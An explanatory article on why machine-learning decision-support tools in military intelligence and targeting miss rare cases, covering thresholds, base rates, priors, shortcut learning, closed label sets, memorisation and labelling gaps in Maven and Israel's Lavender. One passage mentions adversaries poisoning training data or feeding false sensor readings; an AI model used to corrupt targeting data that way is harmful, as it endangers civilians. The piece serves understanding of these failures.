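# Training data limits in AI decision support: why rare cases are missed and how analysts can learn to notice

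## What is an AI decision-support tool, and what does it learn from?

An AI decision-support tool is software that detects, ranks or recommends while a person makes the decision. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such tools to search imagery, sort reports, rank possible targets and compare plans, and hospitals, police forces and airports use similar ones. Most recent tools rely on machine learning, so their behaviour comes from past examples, called training data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A tool tends to do well on cases that resemble its training data, but it may miss or misread cases that don't, and the screen may not show that this has happened.

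Computer aids to military decisions are much older than machine learning. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program always returns the same answer for the same input, and a user who doubts the answer can check the formula, which isn't possible with a learned model. They use the term "decision support" because it is widely used, but they distrust the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps, when in many instances they think it seems to diminish the human role.

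### What the tools do

The simplest job is detection, in which a computer-vision model (one that takes images as input) searches a satellite photograph or video frame for certain kinds of object and marks where each one is. Other tools score people, places or events, and the user works down the list from the top. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists tasks that officials and vendors, most of them American, have proposed for such software, from spotting odd ship movements and mapping social networks to selecting artillery targets and forecasting political instability. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adds decisions about whom to detain and for how long.

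Past examples support some of these tasks far better than others. Probasco and colleagues compare these tasks with weather forecasting, which is reliable only about a week ahead despite plentiful measurements and well-understood physics. Forecasts of uprisings and enemy attacks lack both, so they deserve more suspicion than a count of trucks.

The newest tools use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to summarise reports and draft options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how a session might go. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The tool combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move,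 they ask for a plan that uses only the aircraft already overhead. The tool drafts one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm.

The US Department of Defense's Maven Smart System already does much of this. It began with an April 2017 memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which created a team to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against ISIS and to organise the labelling of data. The team started with 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes the image models. The Smart System is the software platform, built by Palantir, that shows the models' detections on a map beside other feeds. US Central Command had 179 of these other feeds in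 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A detected object appears in a yellow box, and the user can select it, compare the weapons within reach by distance, time and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. Every US combatant command uses the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

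Language models play a smaller role here than many people assume. In the war with Iran, they sped up the steps leading to a decision but did not find the targets through computer vision, the reporter Katrina Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

People make decisions at several points in the process. Analysts confirm or reject the labels that the image models propose. In the version that the US Army tested in its exercises, somebody chooses a target and the request to strike it goes up the chain of command for approval, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. On the legal side, the ICRC holds that only a person can judge whether an attack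 would cause excessive civilian harm, and that no technical indicator can replace that judgement.

All of these people, however, start from something the tool proposed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". If the model fails to mark a vehicle, no officer receives a request to approve or refuse. Fewer people may be looking, too. With the Smart System, a team of 20 did what had taken 2,000 people in 2003, and the smaller team probably has less time for imagery in which the tool found nothing.

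### How a model learns from examples

To train a detection model, human annotators first go through images, draw a box round each object of interest and label it, for example as "tank" or "truck". The work is slow and expensive. On its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, mentions millions of labels and a planned labelling effort worth more than $700 million.

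The model itself is a long calculation containing a very large number of adjustable values, or parameters. Before training these values are arbitrary, and so are the answers. Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The training program feeds in a labelled image, and the model calculates an answer.
2. The program compares the answer with the label and measures the error.
3. It shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.
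4. It does the same with the next image, and goes through the whole collection many times.
5. The developers stop when the errors level off, and test the model on labelled images that they had held back.

The model learns to recognise a tank from labelled examples, without being given a definition. In the ICRC's example, software identifies an object as a missile by how closely it matches the objects labelled "missiles" in its training data. The list of labels also limits the model's answers. A detector trained on 38 classes can assign an object to one of them or leave it unmarked, but it cannot report a new kind of object.

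Language models learn from text. During most of their training, the "label" is the next word of a document, so nobody has to write it by hand. The documents can include much of the public web, along with books and computer code. Developers then adjust the model with examples of good answers and with ratings. The breadth of the text lets one model handle many tasks, but it also makes it hard for a user to tell which cases the training data lacked. With a detector, a user can at least ask for the list of classes and where the images came from.

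### Confidence scores, thresholds and error rates

For each possible object, a detection model produces a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1, which a user may see as a percentage. The ICRC imagines a tool that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank. Sometimes about 85 of every 100 vehicles with that score are tanks, but the model produces the score in the same calculation as the label, and training does not guarantee that the score matches how often the tool is right. The true figure might be 60 of every 100.

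Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the tool raises an alert. With a threshold of 0.5, a vehicle that scores 0.52 gets a box on the screen and one that scores 0.49 does not. An ordinary display leaves the second vehicle unmarked, just like a field that scored 0.01, so the analyst can't see that the model gave it a much higher score. Designers can show weak detections in another colour or send a middle band of scores to a person for review, but both options take analysts' time. Lowering the threshold flags more real objects but also produces more false alerts.

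Three measures describe the result. We can illustrate them with an invented set of 1,000 satellite images, 20 of which show a missile launcher.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher in the image | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No launcher | 24 | 956 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the tool finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 16 of 40, or 40%. The base rate is the share of all items examined that are real cases, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

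Accuracy, the share of images the tool gets right, is nearly useless here. The tool in the table is right on 972 images, or 97.2%. A tool that never raised an alert would be right on 980 but find no launchers.

Precision depends on the base rate, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the tool still finds 80% of launchers and raises false alarms on about 2.4% of the other images, but launchers become ten times rarer, at 2 in 1,000. For every 1,000 images, it will still raise about 24 false alarms but, on average, fewer than two correct alerts, so precision falls from 40% to about 6%. An analyst who has to dismiss fifteen false alarms for every real launcher may well ask for a higher threshold, which lowers recall.

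The four missed launchers are harder to notice than the 24 false alarms. A false alarm appears on the screen, where an analyst can inspect and reject it. The misses are among 960 unmarked images, one in every 240, and someone would have to open those images to find them.

### Bad training data and bad operational data

When a tool gives a wrong answer, people often blame "bad data", which can mean either of two faults that need different fixes. The fault may be in the training data, which the model learned from, perhaps years earlier, or in the operational data, which are the images, reports and records the tool reads during use.

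A gap in the training data makes the model misread its input. If every launcher in the training images stood in a desert, the model may miss one in a snowy forest, even in a sharp, recent photograph where a trained analyst would spot it at once. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to recognise flooded buildings in aerial photographs of Houston, which would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. According to Bateman and Manson, Maven's early models had the same problem in Ukraine in 2022 because they were not suited to snow or tanks.

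When the operational data is wrong, a model can work as designed and still produce a wrong result. For example, if a database still lists a building as a barracks three years after it became a clinic, a tool that ranks buildings by military importance will place it high on the list, as it should given that record. Press reports on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, point to outdated intelligence of this kind.

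Giving the same input to a competent person is a rough way to tell the faults apart. If the person gets the right answer, the fault is more likely in the training; if not, it is more likely in the input. The test is rough because people bring outside knowledge and may happen to know about the clinic. The faults need different repairs. Fixing the missed launcher requires new labelled images and a retrained model, while the clinic case requires a corrected record, and more training images would not help.

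An enemy can exploit either weakness. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the material a model learns from, from false sensor readings fed to a finished model during operations. The faults can also combine. If annotators use the old database to label the next batch of training images, the new model learns the stale record.

### Two meanings of "bias"

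*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes two senses in which people use the word "bias" when discussing training data. In the neutral sense, bias is a skew towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. For example, a self-driving car that learned from London data will perform better in London, which may be exactly what a developer wants if they plan to sell the car only there. In the other sense, bias is unfair treatment, where the system works systematically worse for people of a certain gender, age or ethnicity and so repeats an existing social inequality. Engineers who care about reliability tend to use the neutral sense, while governments that have raised the issue in talks on military AI mostly mean unfair treatment.

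Poor coverage can produce both. Coverage is how well the training data represent the cases the tool will be used on. Blanchard and Bruun note that data sets may under-represent populations, environments or scenarios. Their example is a tool meant to recognise buildings that the laws of war protect. If its examples of churches and other civilian buildings all follow Western styles, the tool has a statistical skew towards those shapes. In a country with different architecture, it may fail to recognise a place of worship, which puts the people who gather there at risk.

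Either kind of bias can occur without the other. A model that misses launchers in snow is skewed without being unfair to any social group. A model with equal error rates for everyone can still serve an unfair purpose, because prejudice may affect where, and against whom, a force uses it. More examples can correct the skew in the model, but they don't change how the force chooses to use it.

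## Why does a trained model overlook rare cases?

The model that misses missile launchers in snow may have been trained without any snow images. But models also do badly on cases that appear only a few times in their training data, so a tool may fail in snow even when its developer truthfully tells a customer that the data included snow. Several mechanisms cause this, often together, and more data or a larger model weakens some of them much more than others.

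### Training minimises average error

Training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all the training examples, where loss measures how wrong an answer is. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard name for this, empirical risk minimisation. Every example has the same weight in the average, so a subgroup with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight.

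Suppose a training set has 9,900 desert images and 100 snow images, and training could arrive at either of two models.

| | Errors in desert | Errors in snow | Total errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99 (1%) | 60 (60%) | 159 | 1.59% |
| Model B | 198 (2%) | 20 (20%) | 218 | 2.18% |

Training favours model A because it has the lower average error, even though it gets most of the snow images wrong. Model B makes 40 fewer errors in snow but 99 more in the desert. Model B would have the lower average only if more than about 244 of every 10,000 images showed snow. The calculation doesn't account for where the force will fight or how much harm a missed launcher would do. In a snow-covered country, model A would make three times as many errors as model B.

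The example assumes that no available model does well in both desert and snow. That may hold for a small model, but a large neural network has enough parameters to fit almost every training image from either place. Sagawa and colleagues tested both small and large models with Waterbirds, a data set they built by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

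When the researchers strongly penalized large parameter values to stop the model from fitting everything, the result resembled model A. The model got 97.6% of the training images right, but only 35.7% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On new images, the figures were 95.7% and 21.3%. With ordinary settings, the model got every training image right, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, it averaged 97.3% but got only 60.0% right in the worst combination. The averaging trade-off can't explain that last result, because the model made no errors on the training images.

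### Learned frequencies act as a prior

A model that has learned its training data perfectly may still reject a rare case, because it has also learned how common each label was. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain this to military readers in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. A classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input, as if cases occurred in the same mix as in its training data. A label's prior is its probability before anyone looks at the input.

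Bayes' rule shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a vehicle is either a rare type of launcher or an ordinary truck, and the details in the image are 20 times likelier if it is the launcher. To get the probability of each possibility, multiply its prior by how likely it makes the image, and divide by the total for both. With p as the share of launchers:

P(launcher, given the image) = 20 × p / (20 × p + 1 × (1 − p))

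If a launcher is 20 times as likely as another vehicle to produce a given image, and launchers made up 1% of the training examples, the model's probability that the image shows a launcher is 0.20 / 1.19, or about 17%. If launchers are really 30% of the vehicles in the area, the correct probability for the same image is 6.0 / 6.7, or about 90%. A tool with a threshold of 50% would raise no alert in the first case. To reach that threshold, a launcher would have to be 99 times as likely as another vehicle to produce the image. At a true share of 30%, a little over twice as likely would be enough.

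The prior is useful when it matches the real mix of objects. If launchers really are 1% of the objects the tool processes, 17% is the correct answer, and a tool that ignored the low base rate would give its users far too many false alarms. The prior causes errors when the mix changes, for instance because an enemy has moved its launchers into the area. Someone who knew the new mix could correct the score by arithmetic, since going from 1% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 42. Usually nobody knows the new mix, and the model doesn't store the old one as a number that a user could look up. Most deployed models also stop learning when training ends, as Stadelmann and colleagues point out, so a run of launchers in the operational data doesn't change the model until someone retrains it.

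A language model can make the same mistake with text. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a question that explicitly says a surgeon is a boy's father, then asks how the surgeon is related to the boy. The model answered "mother." The web contains many versions of a similar riddle to which "mother" is the right answer, and that pattern outweighed the plain wording of the question. This is one anecdote about one model, and newer models may well get it right. Still, a model could make the same error with an intelligence report that matches a familiar kind of event except in one decisive detail.

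### Few examples leave room for shortcuts

A handful of images can't show how much a type of object varies. Suppose half of all launchers carry camouflage nets. If a developer picks four launchers at random, the chance that all four have nets or none do is one in eight. In either case, the model can't learn that the net is optional. With 100 launchers, this practically never happens. Real collections of rare objects may show even less variation than random samples, because several of the images can come from the same place on the same day.

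Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a curve fitted to eleven data points. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve stays near the true one. In a wide gap between two points, it can stray far from the true curve, but it still has a value everywhere in the gap.

When examples are few or too alike, a model often relies on a shortcut, which is something that accompanies the object, such as the background. As long as the background and the object appear together, using either one lowers the training error equally well. In Waterbirds, the model can classify most of the waterbirds correctly from the water behind them, and it can probably fit the 56 exceptions one by one without learning what a waterbird looks like on land.

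Having more exceptions in the training data doesn't always help. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a model to tell blond hair from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which 1,387, less than 1%, showed blond men. On new photographs, the model was right 94.8% of the time on average, but only 41.1% of the time for blond men, the worst result for any combination of hair colour and gender.

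*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how background affects a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. Its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea included "beach" and "water" but not "cow".

Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on more images from those ten and from nine others. The species were the same and the mix of animals was similar, so most of the change was in the background and the light. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at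 familiar ones. They estimated, from trend lines that fit the data loosely, that the classifier needed about 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new locations as it did at familiar ones with 500.

More pictures from the same ten locations hardly helped. Training on all the images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped pictures at new locations from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues also found that the change of location affected detecting an animal much less than identifying it. A detector's score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from about 77% to 71%, and the gap almost disappeared when they used all the frames of a burst. If the same is true of vehicles, an analyst in a new theatre should expect more mislabelled vehicles than missed ones.

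*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews experiments that found a similar problem with military radar images. They used MSTAR, a set of radar images of vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. One network was given only the ground around the vehicles and named the right type over 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten types. Another classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when the researchers removed the ground, and to 27% when they hid the vehicle instead. Part of the drop to 33% may come from the blank background, which was new to the classifier. But accuracy also fell, to 50–60%, in a test that swapped in different ground. Most of the experiments used small networks, and all used this one old data set, so the exact figures may not apply to tools in the field.

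### A fixed list of labels has no answer for a new type

A detector can mislabel an unlisted type or leave it unmarked, but an ordinary classifier has to pick one of its labels. *LORD* (2023) notes that most classification algorithms assume a closed set, in which every class is known before the classifier goes into use. Outside the laboratory, the set is open. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) gives the training examples labels from 1 to K, while the cases in use belong to classes 1 to K + 1, where class K + 1 covers everything that training left out.

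An ordinary classifier puts the new type under an old label because of how its final step works. The model calculates a raw score for each label, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100. Raw scores of 2 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "car" become 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 become the same percentages, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. An object that fits all three labels badly can therefore still appear on the screen as a tank at 67%.

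Adding an "other" label is of limited help. *LORD* distinguishes unknown objects that developers have some examples of from those that nobody included, and a model learns the "other" label only from the first kind. A category built from buses, tractors and cranes may not catch a new kind of launcher, especially if the launcher looks more like a listed truck than like a crane.

Outside the laboratory, missing labels and unfamiliar backgrounds tend to occur together. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that wildlife classifiers sometimes fail catastrophically in a new region because both the scenery and some of the species are new to them. A force that moves to another continent would face both problems.

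A model can also miss a rare case because its set of labels has no category for it. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical Soviet-designed T-72 tank in the hands of an allied army. Every T-72 in the training data belonged to the enemy, so the tool labels this one hostile with 89% confidence. The article lists such "label-space omissions" among the faults that testers should look for. Adding a label for allied T-72s would fix the error only if something visible, such as a marking, set them apart. If the tanks look identical, the image can't show whose they are, and the tool's answer depends entirely on how often each side's tanks appeared in the training data.

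### Why rare kinds require memorisation

Statistics courses usually treat memorising individual examples as a fault, because a model that does it also learns the errors and oddities in its data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorisation is necessary for rare kinds of case when the data has a long tail. In such data, a few kinds are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share. A "kind" can be narrower than a label. For example, birds photographed from below through leaves could be one kind within the label "bird".

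1. Any sample from such data will contain some kinds exactly once and miss others entirely.
2. The model often can't work out the right answer for a kind until it has at least one example of it.
3. A single example may come from a kind so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. Or it may come from a kind that makes up about one in n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples. Nothing in the single example shows which it is.
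4. Ignoring it does no harm if the kind is extremely rare, but otherwise the model will keep making errors on that kind. Long-tailed data have many kinds at about one in n, so a model can come close to the lowest possible error only by memorising all the single examples, the useless ones included.

Feldman defines memorisation as a difference between two probabilities. The first is the chance that a trained model gives the right label for a training example, and the second is the chance that it would do so if the developers had left that example out. A difference near 1 means that the model could not have worked out the label from the rest of the data. The main theorem then sets a minimum for the error:

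expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared once in the training data. Feldman calculates the loss for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, would be the only one of their kind. The model loses at least 0.47/50,000 in accuracy for each of these that it fails to fit, or about 8 percentage points if it fits none of them. A model that guesses among ten labels will get some right by luck, so Feldman puts the total loss at about 7 points.

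The lowest possible error in this example is about 15%, because many new cases belong to kinds that never appeared in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an estimate due to Alan Turing that explains why this figure is close to the 17% above. The share of examples that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. So about 17% of new cases would be unfamiliar, and guessing among ten labels would get a tenth of those right, leaving an error of about 15%.

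Anything that limits memorisation therefore reduces accuracy most for small groups. In Feldman's example, a model is trained on 60,000 examples, five-sixths from one group and one-sixth from another, with the same number of kinds in each group. A moderate limit on memorisation raises the error rate by 1.5 percentage points in the large group and 3.5 in the small one. Compressing a model also limits memorisation, and Feldman cites experiments in which it raised errors most on atypical examples. This could matter for a model that has to be compressed to fit on a drone's computer.

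The theory relies on an assumption about how often each kind occurs, so it can't be checked directly. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for its consequences in real photographs. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, each time with a random 70% of the training images. For any one image, they could compare the models trained on it with those that weren't. Leaving out each image in turn and retraining would have taken millions of runs.

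They found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on a single training image. In most pairs the two photographs looked alike and unlike the rest of their class, as the theory predicts. The strongest pairs were often near-duplicates or shots from the same series, an accident of how people collected the images. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker than these.

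Feldman and Zhang then removed the training half of such pairs from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy over the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, so a developer who watched the average would have seen little change. The memorised images included unusual views, ambiguous pictures and labelling errors. Cleaning up the data by removing odd-looking images could therefore delete a tool's only training example of a rare vehicle.

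Memorising a rare example doesn't guarantee that a model will get similar cases right. Feldman's argument assumes that learning one example of a kind helps the model with others of that kind, but in Waterbirds this largely failed. The model fitted every waterbird on land in its training data and still got many new ones wrong. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can make a model worse if many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far some of the later theory applies to typical data sets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

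### Do larger models still have the problem?

The models in these experiments were small by today's standards. Larger models and more data have since reduced the problem for some rare cases, but much less for others.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early measurement for language models. For quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000. People who had the relevant text did best on the rarer questions, so the model's lower accuracy on them wasn't simply because they were harder.

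To check that the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both versions did badly on questions that had had few. Supplying the relevant text along with the question removed most of the disadvantage of rare facts. Relying on larger models alone looked hopeless. The researchers extended the trend for BLOOM models and estimated that human-level accuracy on rare facts would take more than 10^18 parameters, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had.

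In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that connect images with text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in examples. If going from 100 images of a vehicle to 1,000 adds ten percentage points, for instance, the next ten points require a total of 10,000 images and the ten after that require 100,000. The pattern remained when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and when they used wholly synthetic training data.

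The researchers then built a test from the 290 rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 models did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap seemed to narrow for larger models. Collecting another data set from the web wouldn't have helped much, because concepts that were rare in one collection were mostly rare in the others too.

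*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested language models on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. It measured separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce the fact when asked, which Kandpal and colleagues had measured together. The leading models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but had more trouble recalling them. Small models had not stored many of the rare facts. Increasing model size has therefore improved the storage of rare facts more than the forecast of 10^18 parameters suggested, and the remaining difficulty is mostly in recall.

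That result covers facts that have a Wikipedia page, even a rarely read one. In a survey of the wider field, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, however, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that scaling has raised average performance but that failures persist on infrequent, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. Intelligence questions often fall into several of these categories at once.

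Image models are also limited by what their training data contained. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested combinations of objects that had never appeared together in training. How often each object had appeared on its own still predicted how well the models did, across different designs and sizes. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examined details that captions seldom mention, such as whether a photograph shows the moment before or after an event. Only about 0.2% of the captions it studied included this kind of reasoning about time, and the larger models did not overcome the shortage. A model can train on thousands of pictures of a convoy and still learn little about whether it is arriving or leaving if the captions don't mention it.

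A model may invent an answer when its training data lacks a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* links Turing's estimate to such answers. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, it derives a minimum error rate from the share that appear exactly once in the training data, provided the model answers rather than admitting it doesn't know. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behaved much the same when tested on nonexistent concepts as they do on rare real ones. An analyst who asks about an obscure militia may therefore get a fluent description whether the training data contained two documents about it or none.

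## How do gaps get into intelligence and targeting data?

A launcher parked in snow becomes a training example only if a sensor passes over it, somebody keeps the footage in a usable form, and an annotator labels it correctly. The losses at these steps compound. If drones film 40 of every 100 such launchers, half the footage is usable, and annotators label four in five correctly, 16 good examples remain. In a desert where drones fly every day, the same steps might leave 70. Most of the public evidence on how these gaps arise comes from Maven and from Israeli targeting in Gaza, and much of it comes from interviews, because outsiders can't inspect either set of training data.

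### Drones film where a force is already fighting

Maven's founders had China in mind, but the project needed drone video, and US drones were mostly filming elsewhere. Manson told The Wire China that the team began with footage from the Middle East because the United States was in active combat there. The team worked within existing military structures in places like Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan. The enemies were ISIS, al-Qaeda and their proxies, according to the Modern War Institute, so the drones would have filmed few warships or large tank formations. A big effort to collect images of Chinese vessels began only in 2023, six years after the project started.

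The Maven team had access to several years of older video that might have widened the coverage, but the military had stored it in cupboards and the team couldn't make it work with current systems. For new footage, such as video from helicopters, the team needed permission from whichever group held it. The coverage of Maven's early training data therefore depended on file formats and office politics as well as on where the drones flew.

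Gaps can also arise from how much activity a video shows. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) quotes Lieutenant General John Shanahan, Maven's director, describing the aim as "finding the juicy parts where there's activity". If developers choose their training clips the same way, few clips will show a launcher that sits under a net for a week.

Israel had far denser coverage of Gaza, which is only 141 square miles. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), describes billions of pieces of intelligence that the Israeli military gathered over several years from drones, F-35 aircraft, seismic monitors and other sensors. But adversaries also control part of what sensors can detect, and by 2021 Hamas had moved command posts, weapons and even some rocket launch sites into about 220 miles of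 tunnels.

### Labelling errors swamp rare labels

Maven's first annotators were volunteers from the US military services. In Manson's account, their labels were not good or consistent enough, and some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried several commercial companies, with varying success. Manson says labelling still causes problems, despite the NGA's $700 million contract.

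The Intercept (2019) found that some of the early commercial labelling for Maven went to crowd workers who didn't know the Pentagon was involved. They worked through websites that pay as little as $1 an hour for short tasks. A worker who doesn't know what the images are for may be able to draw a box round a truck, but has no particular reason to look closely at what it is carrying.

A low error rate can still make a rare label unreliable. Suppose annotators label images of 10,000 ordinary trucks and 50 launchers, and they mistake 1% of the trucks for launchers and 20% of the launchers for trucks. They will have labeled 140 vehicles as launchers, and 100 of those will be trucks.

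| | Labelled "launcher" | Labelled "truck" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truck | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 140 | 9,910 | 10,050 |

A contractor could truthfully report that almost 99% of the labels are right. But 100 of the 140 examples labelled "launcher" are trucks, so a model trained on them learns what a launcher looks like mostly from trucks. A second annotator could recheck those 140 images in an afternoon. Finding the ten launchers labelled "truck" would mean checking 9,910 images, and those ten may well be the unusual launchers that would most improve the model.

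### Israel did not keep the targets that analysts rejected

A targeting model also needs examples of things that resemble targets but aren't. JINSA reports that the Israeli military lacked data to train its algorithms on "what is not a target" because it hadn't kept records of the possible targets that analysts examined and rejected.

JINSA had no obvious motive to invent this. Its task force of retired American officers admired the Israeli system and credited it with more detailed and accurate target files than in 2014. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israeli military intelligence briefed JINSA's vice president for policy on its AI in 2021, and the claim may well come from that briefing. The Israeli military may have started keeping the records since then.

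With no negative examples, a classifier can reach zero training error by labelling everything a target. Developers can avoid this by using unlabelled cases, such as randomly chosen buildings, as negatives. The model then has something to compare targets with, but these cases are too easy to tell apart from targets.

Suppose 80% of command posts have many visitors at night, compared with 5% of ordinary buildings. Night visitors then multiply the odds that a building is a command post by 16. But among the candidates that analysts examined and rejected, which might include clinics and bakeries, perhaps 70% have night visitors too. Night visitors multiply the odds by only 1.14 when the comparison is with these buildings, so they barely help distinguish a command post. A model trained to tell command posts from random buildings learns the factor of 16 and gives the bakery a high score. An analyst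 may already have identified the building as a bakery, but if that wasn't recorded, the model can't learn from it and another analyst may have to check the same building again.

The same problem arises with intercepted conversations. The Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that an internal audit found the software couldn't distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. A model can learn that distinction only from examples of both, including calls that an analyst checked and found to be about fruit.

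Unlabelled data cause a further problem, because some of the supposed negatives are real targets that nobody has found. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* uses a quantity called the propensity score, e(x), for the chance that a real case with features x has received a label. In medicine, for instance, a sick person is likelier to see a doctor, and so to get a diagnosis, if they have money and severe symptoms. If developers treat every unlabelled case as a negative, the model estimates

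score(x) = e(x) × P(target, given x)

Suppose 60% of possible launch sites are real, both in the open and under trees. Analysts have found half of the real sites in the open but only a tenth of those under trees. The model will learn scores of 0.5 × 60% = 30% for sites in the open and 0.1 × 60% = 6% for sites under trees. At a threshold of 20%, the tool raises alerts only in the open, where analysts were already finding sites. Dividing each score by e(x), the share of real sites that analysts found, would recover 60% in both places, but knowing e(x) would require a count of the sites that everyone had missed.

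### Who counted as an operative in Lavender's training data?

The labels in training data may be too broad. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, drew on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a tool called Lavender that rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said the model learned from information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for people with similar features.

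One source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to civil defence workers and to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. He objected that these people communicated like civilians. A model that had learned to treat such communication patterns as a sign of militancy would be more likely to pick out other civilians when the army applied it to the whole population.

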